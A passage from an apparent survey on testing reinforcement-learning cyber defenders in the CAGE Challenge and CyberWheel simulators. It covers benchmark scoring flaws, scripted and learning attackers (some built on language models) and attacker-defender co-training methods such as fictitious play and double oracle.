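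In a 100-step game, a defender that never acts loses 1,134 points to B-line and 972 to Meander. The best entry that Kiely and colleagues list lost about 14 and 17. As a class, entries with several policies and a selector did best. Typically, each policy trains against one attacker, and the selector identifies the attacker and switches to the matching policy. The winner of the first challenge, an easier contest, used the same idea. It lost 8.09 points to B-line and 4.58 to Meander over 100 steps, according to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A selector suits a test with a short, known list of attackers, but it has no matching policy for an attacker who isn't on the list.

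By the end of the second challenge, the leading entries had learned to defend very well against the two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes six entries, one of which took second place, and a comparison defender that received no false or missing alerts and knew which attacker it faced. The comparison defender lost a total of 54.7 points over the six combinations of attacker and game length. The contest winner lost 54.6 without these advantages. Wolk and colleagues had not tuned the comparison defender much, so a better-tuned one might have lost fewer points. Still, there was probably little left to gain against these two attackers, and higher scores on the benchmark would be little evidence of how well a defender handles others.

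### Swapping the attacker

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested how defenders perform when the attacker changes after training. They used MiniCAGE, which *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes as a faster version of the second challenge, with the same attackers but without the bugs. One defender trained against B-line, one against Meander and one against a mixture of the two. The table gives average scores with 95 percent confidence intervals.

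| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained on B-line loses more than five times as much to Meander as to B-line because Meander is unfamiliar. Meander is no more sophisticated than B-line and starts with less information about the network.

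McFadden and colleagues conclude that mixed training reduces the damage, but the benefit depends on the measure. Compared with the defender trained on B-line, the mixed defender does 24.9 points better against Meander and 21.2 points worse against B-line. On the mixed test it leads by only 1.2 points, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Its worst result (−79.2) is also no better than that of the defender trained on Meander alone (−79.0).

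Mixed training does better on regret, measured as the gap from the best score in each column. The mixed defender's largest gap is 21.2 points, compared with 43.1 for the defender trained on B-line and 60.0 for the one trained on Meander. Mixed training is therefore a reasonable choice for an operator who expects one of these two attackers but doesn't know which, though the experiment doesn't show how it would do against a third.

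A second experiment kept the attacker's strategy fixed and changed only who moves first in each step. In the original simulation, the defender always moves first.

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 (−16.7 to −14.8) | −21.0 (−23.1 to −19.0) | −18.3 (−19.6 to −17.0) |
| Defender first | −72.7 (−79.9 to −65.6) | −17.2 (−17.7 to −16.7) | −45.5 (−49.0 to −42.0) |
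| Random order | −28.4 (−31.2 to −25.6) | −19.9 (−20.6 to −19.2) | −24.6 (−26.2 to −22.9) |

The defender trained in the original order loses about four times as much when the attacker moves first. Real attackers don't take turns, so this defender depends on a simulator detail that no real network would reproduce. On the random-order test, the defender always trained with the attacker moving first did better than the one trained with random order, so more variety in training was not the best remedy.

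Wolk and colleagues had already found this weakness in 2022, when they changed Meander's rule so that it could attack machines it had already exploited. The changed attacker, RandomMeander, wastes turns on machines it still controls, and it does less damage than Meander to a network with no active defence (794 points compared with 972 over 100 steps). Yet five of the six learned defenders did worse against it, by 11 to 65 percent. The loss for their best contest entry rose from 19.5 points to 26.8. Wolk and colleagues think this is because RandomMeander tries to retake machines it has lost, which the defenders had never encountered. The sixth defender's loss fell from 57.9 points to 42.1, but it was still the weakest. These results are evidence that the defenders are brittle, although the other five's losses remained small in absolute terms.

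Changing the network did more harm. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, the total loss of their entry, which had placed second in the contest, rose from 57.1 to 172.3. Each bit of the defender's input refers to a particular machine, and the decoys it learned to use work only on particular operating systems. After a similar swap among four user machines, the same entry lost 166.2, while the tenth-placed entry lost 95.2. A more plausible change, giving the attacker a few extra routes between machines, raised the second-placed entry's loss only to 71.2.

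McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers, published from 2018 to 2025, that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They found that 23 of them (35 percent) failed to deal with non-stationarity, meaning that the attacker, the network or the software changes over time. Another 13 dealt with it partly, and the remaining 30 either handled it adequately or studied a task where it did not arise. The most common failure was treating the opponent as fixed. The review excluded multi-agent systems, and only seven of its papers were about autonomous cyber defence and four about cyber-physical systems. The 35 percent therefore describes the wider field and should not be used as an estimate for teams of agents that defend plants.

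### Five defenders and a finite-state attacker

The fourth challenge, which ran from February to May 2024, is closer to multi-agent defence. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the organisers' guide, describes the network of a military base that coordinates drone patrols, though the simulation does not include the drones' flight. The base has a headquarters network and two deployed networks, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. One defending agent covers the headquarters, and four others each cover one deployed zone. Some of the agents can exchange 8-bit messages. The attack starts in a contractor's network, which has no defender, and the attacker can never lose its last foothold there.

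Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, and the simulator varies these numbers to discourage defenders from memorizing one layout. Every machine has a simulated user who works locally or connects to services elsewhere. Users occasionally set off false alarms or open phishing emails that let the attacker in.

Most of the reward depends on these users. The team loses points when a user can't work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a service. Blocking traffic or restoring a machine can also lose points by interfering with users' work. The penalties change over three mission phases. In the first, no mission has priority. In the second, the penalty for a user's failed task or an attacker's disruption in the operational zone of deployed network A rises from 1 point to 10. In the third, the high penalties move to deployed network B.

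Actions also take time, unlike those in the second challenge. Restoring a machine takes five steps, removing an intruder takes three, and analysing a machine or planting a decoy takes two. The contest is more realistic in this respect than the two-tank model of Le and Stadler, where every action takes effect immediately.

The standard attacker is a finite-state program. CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, a tutorial from the organisers, explains that it keeps a state for each machine it has found, such as "known", "scanned" or "root access". It picks a machine at random, then draws an action from probabilities that depend only on that machine's state. For example, once it has root access and has mapped the surrounding part of the network, it is equally likely to disrupt the machine's service or to degrade it for the users. The attacker responds to the success or failure of its own actions, but its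 rule does not depend on how the defenders tend to behave. For the official score, a team plays 100 games of 500 steps against this one attacker.

### What a CAGE 4 score contains

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) published *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of the fourth CAGE challenge, in November. They know of no cyber defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, so the case for such defenders depends heavily on simulator scores like those from CAGE 4.

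The audit covers KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers usually compare their own with because they can run them. KEEP represents the network as a graph and came fifth of 14 in the contest with a score of −193.68. None of the four teams ahead of it, including the leader at −113.81, released its code. H-MARL Expert uses a hierarchy of policies, and its designers reported a score of −129.53 after the contest had ended.

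Rice and colleagues reproduced both published scores, measuring −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert. The 95 percent intervals are about 20 points wide and contain the published figures. Doing nothing scores about −6,593, so both defenders clearly learned to defend the network against this attacker. The audit's criticism is about what the scores include.

The simulator deducts one point from the team's score for every Restore it requests, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the contest guide. KEEP requests about 77 Restores per game, and the penalty makes up 41 percent of its total loss. H-MARL Expert requests about 37, which account for 27 percent of its loss. When Rice and colleagues ran the two on the same 100 games, their scores were 50.9 points apart, and the Restore penalty accounted for 40.3 of those points. The penalty represents downtime but is the same for every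 machine, so most of the gap between the two defenders could disappear if a plant operator valued downtime differently.

The simulator also discards any order that reaches an agent while the agent is still carrying out the previous one. It gives no error message, and it still deducts the point if the discarded order was a Restore. The maintainers describe this behaviour as intended. According to the contest guide, agents should wait, but the observation described in the guide doesn't show whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert get this information from the simulator's raw output.

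Rice and colleagues switched off each defender's check for busy agents to measure its effect on the score. KEEP's score fell from −187.3 to −286.9 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.4 to −282.4. H-MARL Expert's agents carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 games with or without the check, so its 146-point drop did not reflect any change in how the team defended the network.

This can also mislead researchers into concluding that adding a supervisor to a learned team hurts it. Rice and colleagues wrote a rule that takes an accurate list of the machines the attacker holds and orders KEEP's agents to restore them. When the rule sent orders to busy agents too, the team scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone. When it sent orders only once agents were free, the gap shrank to 5.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance, even though the agents took the same actions in both cases.

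The order of the top two entries on the leaderboard could easily be due to luck. They are only 4.65 points apart, and an average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The official test fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not the ones KEEP uses to choose its actions. Rice and colleagues estimate that KEEP's random choices, and their consequences during the game, explain 89 percent of the variation in its score from game to game (interval 72 to 100 percent).

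KEEP also does much worse if it always takes its most probable action, scoring −552 compared with −187 when it samples from its action probabilities. The standard attacker doesn't study the defender, so it can't be exploiting predictable play, as the attacker could in the guard game of the theory section. One possible explanation is that a deterministic policy with a limited view can get stuck repeating an action that doesn't help. Because the gap is so large, a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which way the defender chose its actions.

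Retraining adds more variation. Rice and colleagues found faults in the training code released with KEEP. The code trains on a single network layout, for example, and the learner uses only five of every 25 games it generates. They added fresh layouts and proper random seeds, kept five games per update, and trained three new copies for 2,000 updates. By design, the copies differed only in their random seed. Their average scores were −316.7, −218.7 and −190.0, a spread of 127 points, which is about two and a half times the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Two of the three copies were still improving at the end, so longer training might narrow the spread. Even so, a single trained copy is weak evidence about a training method. McFadden and colleagues found that 38 of the 66 papers they reviewed did not discuss variation between training runs.

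### Wrecker, a more damaging script

Rice and colleagues also wrote their own attacker, Wrecker, which has the same states and available actions as the standard attacker and doesn't learn. They changed the probabilities so that Wrecker gains root access faster and then spends more time causing damage. When the standard attacker has root access on a machine in an area it hasn't yet mapped, it spends half its turns looking for more machines. Wrecker spends 5 percent of its turns doing that and the rest disrupting or degrading services. They also made Wrecker favor machines it already controls, which get 64 percent of the weight when it chooses its next target.

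| Defender | Standard attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.3 | −1,115.7 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.4 | −842.8 |

Losses are about six times as large for both defenders. H-MARL Expert stays ahead, so their ranking survives this change of attacker.

Intermediate versions show that most of the extra damage came from the attacker returning to machines it already controlled. With only the new probabilities, KEEP scored −317. Adding a 16 percent preference for machines already under control lowered the score to −539, a 32 percent preference to −773 and the full 64 percent to −1,116. The standard attacker moves on after taking a machine, which gives a slow defender time to clean up. Training only against this attacker does little to teach a defender to evict intruders quickly.

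Part of the sixfold increase arises because Wrecker is a harsher attacker, which spends more of its turns on actions that lose the defender points. But much of the loss seems avoidable. The audit's figures imply that a simple rule that sees every compromised machine and restores it would lose only about 275 points to Wrecker. No real defender has that information, so the comparison overstates what KEEP could achieve, but it does show that the network itself does not make such heavy losses inevitable.

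More training against the new script helped only a little. Rice and colleagues continued training three copies of KEEP against Wrecker, and the copies regained an average of 26, 72 and 109 of the more than 1,100 points lost. Against the version with a 32 percent preference, one copy improved by 70 points and the other two got worse by 52 and 124.

Adding more scripts to a test does not necessarily make it harder. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight hand-written attackers from Trident, a framework for attacking learned defenders. Seven of them did less damage than the standard attacker, and the eighth did only slightly more (KEEP scored −206 against it). A test with all nine attackers would have looked much more thorough than the official one, but its worst case would have been almost the same. Wrecker, which needed no search or training, made the worst case more than five times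 as bad as it was with those nine.

### What a fixed set of attackers can establish

A fixed set of attackers works well for regression testing, which checks whether a change to the software has made the defender worse. Because the attackers stay the same, a drop in the score suggests that the change caused it, provided the drop exceeds the random variation between runs. Identical copies of KEEP, run on the same 100 networks with different random choices of action, differed by as much as 14.9 points.

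Testing against a scripted attacker also supports comparisons under one stated threat. The 51-point gap between H-MARL Expert and KEEP is large enough to trust for these two trained copies against the standard attacker. Separating the leaderboard's top two entries, which are 4.65 points apart, would take far more games. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, that gap would reach two standard errors only after about 1,500 games each, rather than 100. Rice and colleagues recommend that authors identify the exact trained copy, the random seeds and sampling mode, the scoring rule and the attacker, and say whether they count the actions agents requested or the actions agents carried out. None of the five published comparisons they examined gives enough information to show that its scores are comparable.

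The average score is the right measure against an attacker that doesn't change, such as malware with a fixed routine. If the attacker adapts, the loss to any script is only a lower bound on what the defender could lose, as is the loss to a trained attacker. KEEP loses 187 points per game to the standard attacker but about 1,100 to Wrecker, which raises the bound to that figure.

Testing against variants of the script is a modest improvement. Rice and colleagues note that the organisers did this in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025), testing the best agents of the top four teams against stealthier and more aggressive attackers. The leaderboard still ranks everyone only on performance against the standard attacker. Whoever writes the variants also has to guess in advance where a defender is weak.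 Rice and colleagues guessed well with Wrecker, but they aimed it at the reward rather than at any particular behaviour of KEEP or H-MARL Expert.

Even with better attackers, these simulations would subtract a fixed number of points for a disruption, whether the affected service supports a payroll system or a pump. Neither challenge can show whether a tank would overflow during the five steps a defender takes to restore the machine that controls it.

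## Tests in which the attacker learns against a fixed defender

A learning attacker plays thousands of games against a copy of the defence and repeats what works, so it can find weaknesses that no one writing an attack script thought of. Four studies from 2026 trained attackers this way, on the CAGE Challenge networks and on CyberWheel, a similar simulator that can handle much larger networks. None of the studies modelled a physical process.

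### How the test works

The tester freezes the defender and records which trained copy it is and how it picks its actions. The tester also fixes what the attacker can observe, which actions it can take and how long it can train. Several attackers then train separately against the frozen defender, ideally by different methods and from different random starts. The tester should report the defender's loss against the strongest attacker, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

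Picking the attacker with the best score also tends to overstate the damage it does, because that attacker was probably lucky. In the audit by Rice and colleagues, an average over 100 games of KEEP against the hand-written attacker Wrecker has a standard error of about 32 points. If four equally good attackers each play 100 games with the same standard error, the largest of the four average losses will exceed the true loss by about 33 points on average. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attacker on one set of games and measuring its damage on another.

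In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers against two fixed defenders for the second CAGE challenge. CardiffUni, like the contest's best entries, has a separate policy for each of the two scripted attackers and a selector that chooses between the policies. The other defender, a version of KEEP, uses a single policy for both. They trained each kind of learning attacker four times and kept the best run. They measured an attacker's success as the share of time steps in which it disrupts the operational server.

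Neither script ever disrupted the server. The learning attackers' results depended heavily on their training reward and on the actions available to them:

| Attacker's actions | CardiffUni, standard reward | CardiffUni, progress reward | KEEP, standard reward | KEEP, progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| With flooding added | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.43 |
| With stealthier exploits | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
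| With both | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The standard reward is based on the defender's penalties, while the progress reward rewards the attacker for each stage it completes on the way to the server. With the original actions, switching from the standard reward to the progress reward raised the attacker's success against CardiffUni from 3 to 66 percent of steps. A tester who had tried only the standard reward would have concluded that CardiffUni was nearly unbeatable.

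KEEP stopped every attacker from reaching the server when they had only the original actions, although its loss per game rose from about 15 or 17 points against the scripts to 42. It failed once the attacker had an exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. KEEP was therefore robust only for one list of attacker actions, so a test report has to state that list.

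The results also contain direct evidence that training did not find a best response. An attacker can ignore an extra action, so adding one can't make a best response less successful. But adding flooding lowered success against CardiffUni from 0.66 to 0.61, and from 0.72 to 0.67 when the attacker already had stealthier exploits. One possible reason is that the progress reward gives credit for flooding several machines first, which may have been an indirect route to the attacker's goal.

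### Trident

In *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a small language model with 7 billion parameters. It reads a summary of an earlier game and writes an attack strategy. A second model, which is not trained, turns the strategy into a program that plays a whole game against the frozen defender. Based on the game's log, the attacker earns points for gaining access and disrupting services and loses points for failed actions. It writes eight strategies for each situation, and training makes it more likely to write strategies like those that scored above the group's average.

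The planner and its programs may use only what an attacker could observe during the game. Each attempt by a program to read hidden data, such as which machines are decoys, incurs a 10-point penalty. On the fourth CAGE network, the program can change how the standard finite-state attacker chooses targets and actions and keeps records, but the standard attacker's code still carries out each action.

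Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each defender. On the CAGE network, each attacker trained for 1.2 million steps, or 2,400 full games. An intruder on a live network would not get 2,400 attempts, so the test represents an attacker who can practise on a copy of the defence.

Four of the defenders play on the fourth CAGE network. They are a retrained copy of KEEP, two versions of H-MARL (HMARL3 and HMARL4), and MARL, in which each agent learns only from its own observations. HMARL3 is the H-MARL Expert of the previous section. The fifth defender is a single agent on a 15-machine CyberWheel network. Each figure in the table is the defender's average score over three runs of 500 games (188 in CyberWheel). Lower scores mean more damage.

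| Attacker | KEEP | HMARL3 | HMARL4 | MARL | CyberWheel defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default script | −202.3 | −132.6 | −940.9 | −171.1 | 4,574.6 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351.4 | −191.6 | −845.0 | −323.9 | 1,919.3 |
| Untrained planner | −498.7 | −598.1 | −1,701.0 | −435.8 | 2,107.8 |
| Untrained planner told to reason step by step | −367.2 | −200.1 | −737.9 | −340.6 | 1,729.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −311.1 | −271.9 | −314.5 | −262.1 | −66.4 |
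| Trident | −2,083.7 | −849.9 | −2,241.7 | −1,716.7 | 35.7 |

Trident did the most damage to all four CAGE defenders. Masukawa and colleagues counted Trident's crashed programs against it but left out those of the untrained planners, so their handling of crashes does not explain Trident's lead. The comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is weak evidence about stronger language models, because the team developed its prompts around the 7-billion-parameter planner.

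### The 628 percent figure

Masukawa and colleagues summarize the CAGE results as an average degradation of 628 percent. For each defender, they divide the extra loss by the loss to the default script:

degradation = (score against script − score against Trident) / |score against script|

For KEEP this is (−202.3 + 2,083.7) / 202.3, or 930 percent. It is 541 percent for HMARL3, 138 percent for HMARL4 and 903 percent for MARL, and the four average 628 percent.

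A defender that does well against the script can show a large percentage increase even if it loses few extra points to Trident, because the increase is divided by a small number. HMARL4 lost 1,301 more points to Trident than to the script, and HMARL3 lost only 717 more, but HMARL4's percentage is about a quarter of HMARL3's because HMARL4 was already doing badly against the script. A defender that lost 10 points to the script and 110 to a learning attacker would have degraded by 1,000 percent and would still be much better than any of these four. Adding up the four defenders' losses before dividing gives a smaller increase of 376 percent, from 1,447 points per game against the script to 6,892 against Trident.

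It is more informative to compare these losses with those of an undefended network, which loses about 6,593 points to the standard attacker. KEEP's loss rose from 3 percent of that amount to 32 percent, and HMARL3's from 2 percent to 13 percent. An undefended network would probably lose even more to Trident. The defenders were much weaker than their published scores suggested, but they still prevented most of the possible damage.

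The CyberWheel defender lost over 99 percent of its reward, but this percentage is on a different scale from those for the CAGE network. That defender starts with a positive score, so a fall to zero is a 100 percent loss. Scores on the CAGE network start below zero, so the percentage loss can go far above 100.

### Weak attackers give false comfort

The ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker trained for 4 million steps, more than three times as many as Trident on the CAGE network. But HMARL4 lost 315 points to it, a third of what it lost to the default script. The attacker had the same actions and targets to choose from as the script, so its poor result mainly reflects failed training. A tester who used only this attacker would have concluded that HMARL4 does better against an adaptive attacker than against a fixed one.

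A test against the ordinary learner alone would also have hidden large differences between the defenders. The four CAGE defenders score within 53 points of each other against that learner, with MARL slightly ahead. Against Trident, their scores span almost 1,400 points, and HMARL3 loses half as much as MARL, the next best defender.

In CyberWheel, however, the ordinary learner did slightly more damage than Trident: the defender scored −66 against the ordinary learner and 36 against Trident. The strongest attack on each defender therefore came from Trident in four cases and from the ordinary learner in one.

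Two other studies provide more evidence that a learning attacker can fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) set out to test security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) systems, which automate a security team's reactions to alerts. They tested a fixed copy of the five-agent H-MARL Expert instead of a commercial product, using the fourth CAGE network.

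Their main attacker combined a language model that was not trained further with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The language model set a goal every 20 steps, or sooner if an action failed, and the controller picked each action. Training lasted up to 48 hours. In some versions, the language model also wrote notes after each game to use in the next. Each attacker played 200 games, and the main measure was the share of games in which it broke into at least one machine beyond its starting point.

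| Attacker | Games with a break-in |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 model with trained controller | 100% |
| The same, with notes | 99.5% |
| Foundation-Sec model with trained controller | 94% |
| The same, with notes | 91% |
| Best of 14 language models alone | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% |

Eight of the 14 language models never broke into a machine on their own. The attacker that used only reinforcement learning repeated one reconnaissance action at nearly every step. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the reward for the hybrid attacker and did not tune it for this one.

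The near-perfect hybrid results are less alarming than they look. H-MARL Expert's job includes cleaning up machines after a break-in, so one compromised machine in 500 steps may do little harm. The study also left out the standard script, so it has no baseline for how often an ordinary scripted attack gets this far.

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, compared attackers built entirely from reinforcement learning with ones built entirely from language models. It used a more demanding measure, the share of games in which the attacker disrupts at least one machine. It tested six attackers on each of three networks, with 200 games per combination. The table gives the best result for each type.

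| Network | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth CAGE challenge | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| CyberWheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| CyberWheel, 1,010 machines | 0% | 55.0% |

The defender on the CAGE network was again an H-MARL Expert policy. In the earlier study, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning alone had achieved nothing against it, but here such an attacker caused disruption in more than three-quarters of games. The new attacker has two levels, a planner and an executor, and its reward is the defender's loss. The earlier failure reflected one attacker's design and training, so it is not evidence that H-MARL Expert can resist reinforcement learning.

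The ranking reverses on the largest network, where the reinforcement-learning attackers gained root access in at most 3.5 percent of games and the best language model did so in 91 percent. On the CAGE network, one language model gained root access in every game but caused disruption in only 2 percent. With 200 games per result, the standard error is below 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain gaps this large. A tester who used only one type of attacker would have badly misjudged the defence on at least one of these networks.

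In CAGE, the reinforcement-learning attackers also averaged about 2.3 successful attacks per game on services labelled as operational technology, though the simulation does not model any pumps or valves for those services to control.

### Learning or just leaving the script

Some of the damage attributed to learning may occur just because the attacker departs from the standard script. H-MARL Expert scored −850 on average against Trident, and Rice and colleagues measured −843 against Wrecker. Both attackers adjust the same settings of the standard attacker, but a person chose Wrecker's values.

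The two studies used different test software and numbers of games, so the 7-point difference is not meaningful. Repeating the Wrecker test with other random choices gave scores between −843 and −916. Rice and colleagues confirmed that the H-MARL files in Trident's repository are identical to the released ones, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Much of the gap between −133 and −850 may therefore come from the attacker departing from the script. The untrained planner's score of −598, about 65 percent of the way from the script's score to Trident's, also suggests this.

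For KEEP, learning seems to matter more. The untrained planner caused only 16 percent of the extra loss that Trident did, and Trident's −2,084 is nearly twice as bad as Wrecker's −1,116. However, Masukawa and colleagues attacked a copy of KEEP that they had retrained, while Rice and colleagues attacked the released one. Retrained copies can differ considerably, so some of this gap could come from differences between the two copies.

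Trident's own results also include a stronger attack on H-MARL Expert. Masukawa and colleagues trained three attackers without letting the system repair faulty programs, to test whether that feature helps. The defender scored −646, −741 and −1,358 against them. They treat the −1,358 run as an outlier, which makes sense when judging how reliable the training method is. But it is the most important of the three runs for judging the defender, because it raises the lower bound on H-MARL Expert's worst-case loss from about 850 points to about 1,360, well beyond anything Wrecker achieved. Leaving the script may explain a typical Trident result, but not this one.

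### How the defenders fail

CardiffUni relies on the scripted attackers' habits to choose between its two policies, which defend well as long as it identifies the attacker correctly. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) tested it against a slower version of the Meander script. CardiffUni chose its policy for B-line and lost heavily. KEEP, which has a single policy, did about as well as before or slightly better. Potteiger and colleagues found the same contrast with learning attackers restricted to the original actions. These attackers reached the server in 66 percent of steps against CardiffUni and never against KEEP.

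A general policy can also do as well against familiar attackers as a specialised one. King and colleagues found that a copy of their defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained on both scripts. McFadden and colleagues found the opposite with their defenders, so the benefit of varied training seems to depend on the defender's design. KEEP is still vulnerable to unfamiliar behaviour, as its losses to Wrecker and Trident on the fourth CAGE network show.

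The CyberWheel defender earns much of its reward when the attacker wastes effort on decoys, and the default scripted attacker keeps attacking them. Trident's attacker learned to give up on suspicious machines using only the results of its own actions. An attacker without inside information can therefore detect a decoy that behaves differently from a real server.

The fall from 4,575 points to 36 probably exaggerates the harm. The defender would also lose the reward it earns from decoys if an attacker avoided them and then did nothing. A plant operator would also need to know how many real servers the attacker disrupted, which can't be determined from the score alone.

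The attacker's reward needed correcting too. By default, CyberWheel rewards the attacker for hitting a decoy and the defender for the successful deception. When Masukawa and colleagues trained an attacker without a penalty for hitting decoys, it attacked them repeatedly, and both sides' rewards rose together. A tester who saw only the defender's rising score could have concluded that the decoys worked. With the penalty, the attacker learned to avoid decoys.

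On the CAGE network, Trident's planner learned to focus more on machines it already had access to and less on reconnaissance. Wrecker tends to do the same. Both attackers benefit when a defender prioritizes poorly after losing machines and is slow to clean up the most important ones.

KEEP carries out about 74 restores per game against Wrecker, nearly as many as against the standard attacker. The simple rule that has access to every compromised machine's status orders about the same number but loses only a quarter as much, so the gap in losses comes from which machines each one restores and when.

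Even against the standard attacker, only 46 percent of KEEP's restores were on machines that an intruder held. Its attempts to remove an intruder without a full restore targeted the right machine 24 percent of the time, barely better than the roughly 19 percent expected from picking machines at random. Part of the problem is therefore detection, which better priorities alone would not fix.

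## Training attacker and defender together

Training a defender against the attacker that found its weakness helped only a little when Rice and colleagues tried it with KEEP and Wrecker. Other researchers change the attacker throughout training, and some build a pool of strategies for both sides. Most of their experiments have a single defender instead of a team, and none of those described here models a physical process.

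### Mixtures of scripts

The simplest way to vary the attacker is to train against several scripted attackers. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that projects in a UK defence research programme had typically used no more than five networks or attackers, and the defenders overfitted to them. The programme therefore wanted more variety.

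A designer who mixes scripts still has to decide how often the defender faces each one. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) studies this in an abstract game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Neither side sees when the other takes it. At each of 100 steps, a player can wait, lose 1 point to check who holds the resource, or lose 2 points to take it. Holding it earns 1 point per step.

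The defenders trained against five scripted attackers. One becomes more likely to strike the longer it has waited, one strikes in bursts, and one strikes at regular intervals. The other two check periodically whether they still hold the resource. If they have lost it, one strikes after a pause and the other strikes on the next turn. The table gives the defender's average reward per game.

| Training | Rising probability | Bursts | Regular | Check, pause, strike | Check, strike | Average |
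|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each script | 30.1 | 42.0 | 46.5 | 57.8 | 23.7 | 40 |
| One script after another | 25.3 | 9.2 | 21.9 | 37.1 | 23.5 | 23 |
| Equal mixture | 25.0 | 26.7 | 11.1 | 56.9 | 9.3 | 26 |
| Weighted mixture | 27.6 | 27.1 | 36.8 | 47.4 | 16.4 | 31 |

The weighted mixture puts more emphasis on attackers against whom the defender often fails to hold the resource for at least half the game. It produced the best single policy, although that policy scored 22 percent lower than the five specialists. On seven variants of the scripts with different timings, the policy averaged 32.3, compared with 14.2 for the defender trained on one script after another. Its worst score was 4.2, against an attacker with longer bursts. The other defenders Cadet and colleagues tested on that attacker all scored below zero.

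The weighting rule has a large effect on the results. When Cadet and colleagues raised the target from 50 to 70 percent of the game, the defender held the resource 81 percent of the time against the familiar scripts, up from 76 percent, but its average on the unfamiliar variants fell from 32.3 to 20.1.

The Flip-PSRO experiment did not measure exploitability. The method is named after a technique that keeps adding newly trained opponents, but the five scripts in this experiment stayed the same throughout. The results therefore cover a known set of attackers and close variants of them.

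### Taking turns, and forgetting

Alternating training replaces the scripts with an attacker that learns. The defender trains against the current attacker, then the attacker trains against the new defender, and so on. This can cycle without settling, as can the simultaneous training that Alqithami uses in a simulated factory. In the earlier game, one guard protects two cells, and an unguarded hit does 3 units of damage at A and 1 at B. Each new defender guards only the cell that the last attacker hit, so the next attacker hits the other cell and does either 1 or 3 units of damage a day.

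A defender that trains only against the newest attacker can also forget how to handle older ones. The PoolFlip defender that trained against one script after another earned 23.5 on the last script, nearly matching the specialist's 23.7. On bursts, the second script in its training, it earned 9.2, compared with the specialist's 42.0.

Keeping past opponents in the training pool reduces forgetting, but it can hurt performance against ordinary attackers. In PoolFlip one policy can play either side, so Cadet and colleagues tried adding earlier versions of the defender to the pool as attackers, and reduced the penalty for a check to 0.1 for this experiment. The policy got better against its earlier versions but worse against scripted attackers, so an operator who mostly faces simple malware would have been better off without this training. When two trained versions played each other, they reached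 a stalemate in which both kept checking and retaking the resource.

Miles, Farmer and colleagues describe a project that trained populations of attackers and defenders together. The project used GPT-4, a language model, to generate 80 computer networks, 60 for training and 20 for testing. Defenders trained on more networks did better on the unseen ones. But all the defenders faced the same population of attackers in the test, so the result gives little evidence of how they would do against new attackers.

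Training against a pool of past opponents has a mathematical basis in fictitious play, where each side plays a best response in each round to the average of the opponent's past choices. In the two-cell game, the daily choices keep switching, but their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, in which the guard is at A three days in four and the attacker hits A one day in four. This convergence holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The defender has to choose cells at random with its long-run frequencies, because its latest choice is always a single cell and an attacker can hit the other one.

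*Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (McDonald, 2023) applies fictitious play to CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE Challenges. In each generation, a new attacker and a new defender start from random policies, and each trains against a sample of earlier opponents until it stops improving. McDonald also tested the competitively trained defender against a new attacker trained specifically against it, a test that most of the later, more elaborate studies lack.

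### Double oracle on two cells

Fictitious play weights past strategies by how often they occurred. Double oracle calculates the best weights for the strategies it has, which usually takes fewer rounds. Each side starts with a small pool of strategies, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the game in which both sides may use only their pools.
2. For each side, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, searching all strategies and not just the pool.
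3. Add each response that improves on the current mixture to its pool. If neither side has one, stop.

Suppose that in the two-cell game both pools start with cell A alone.

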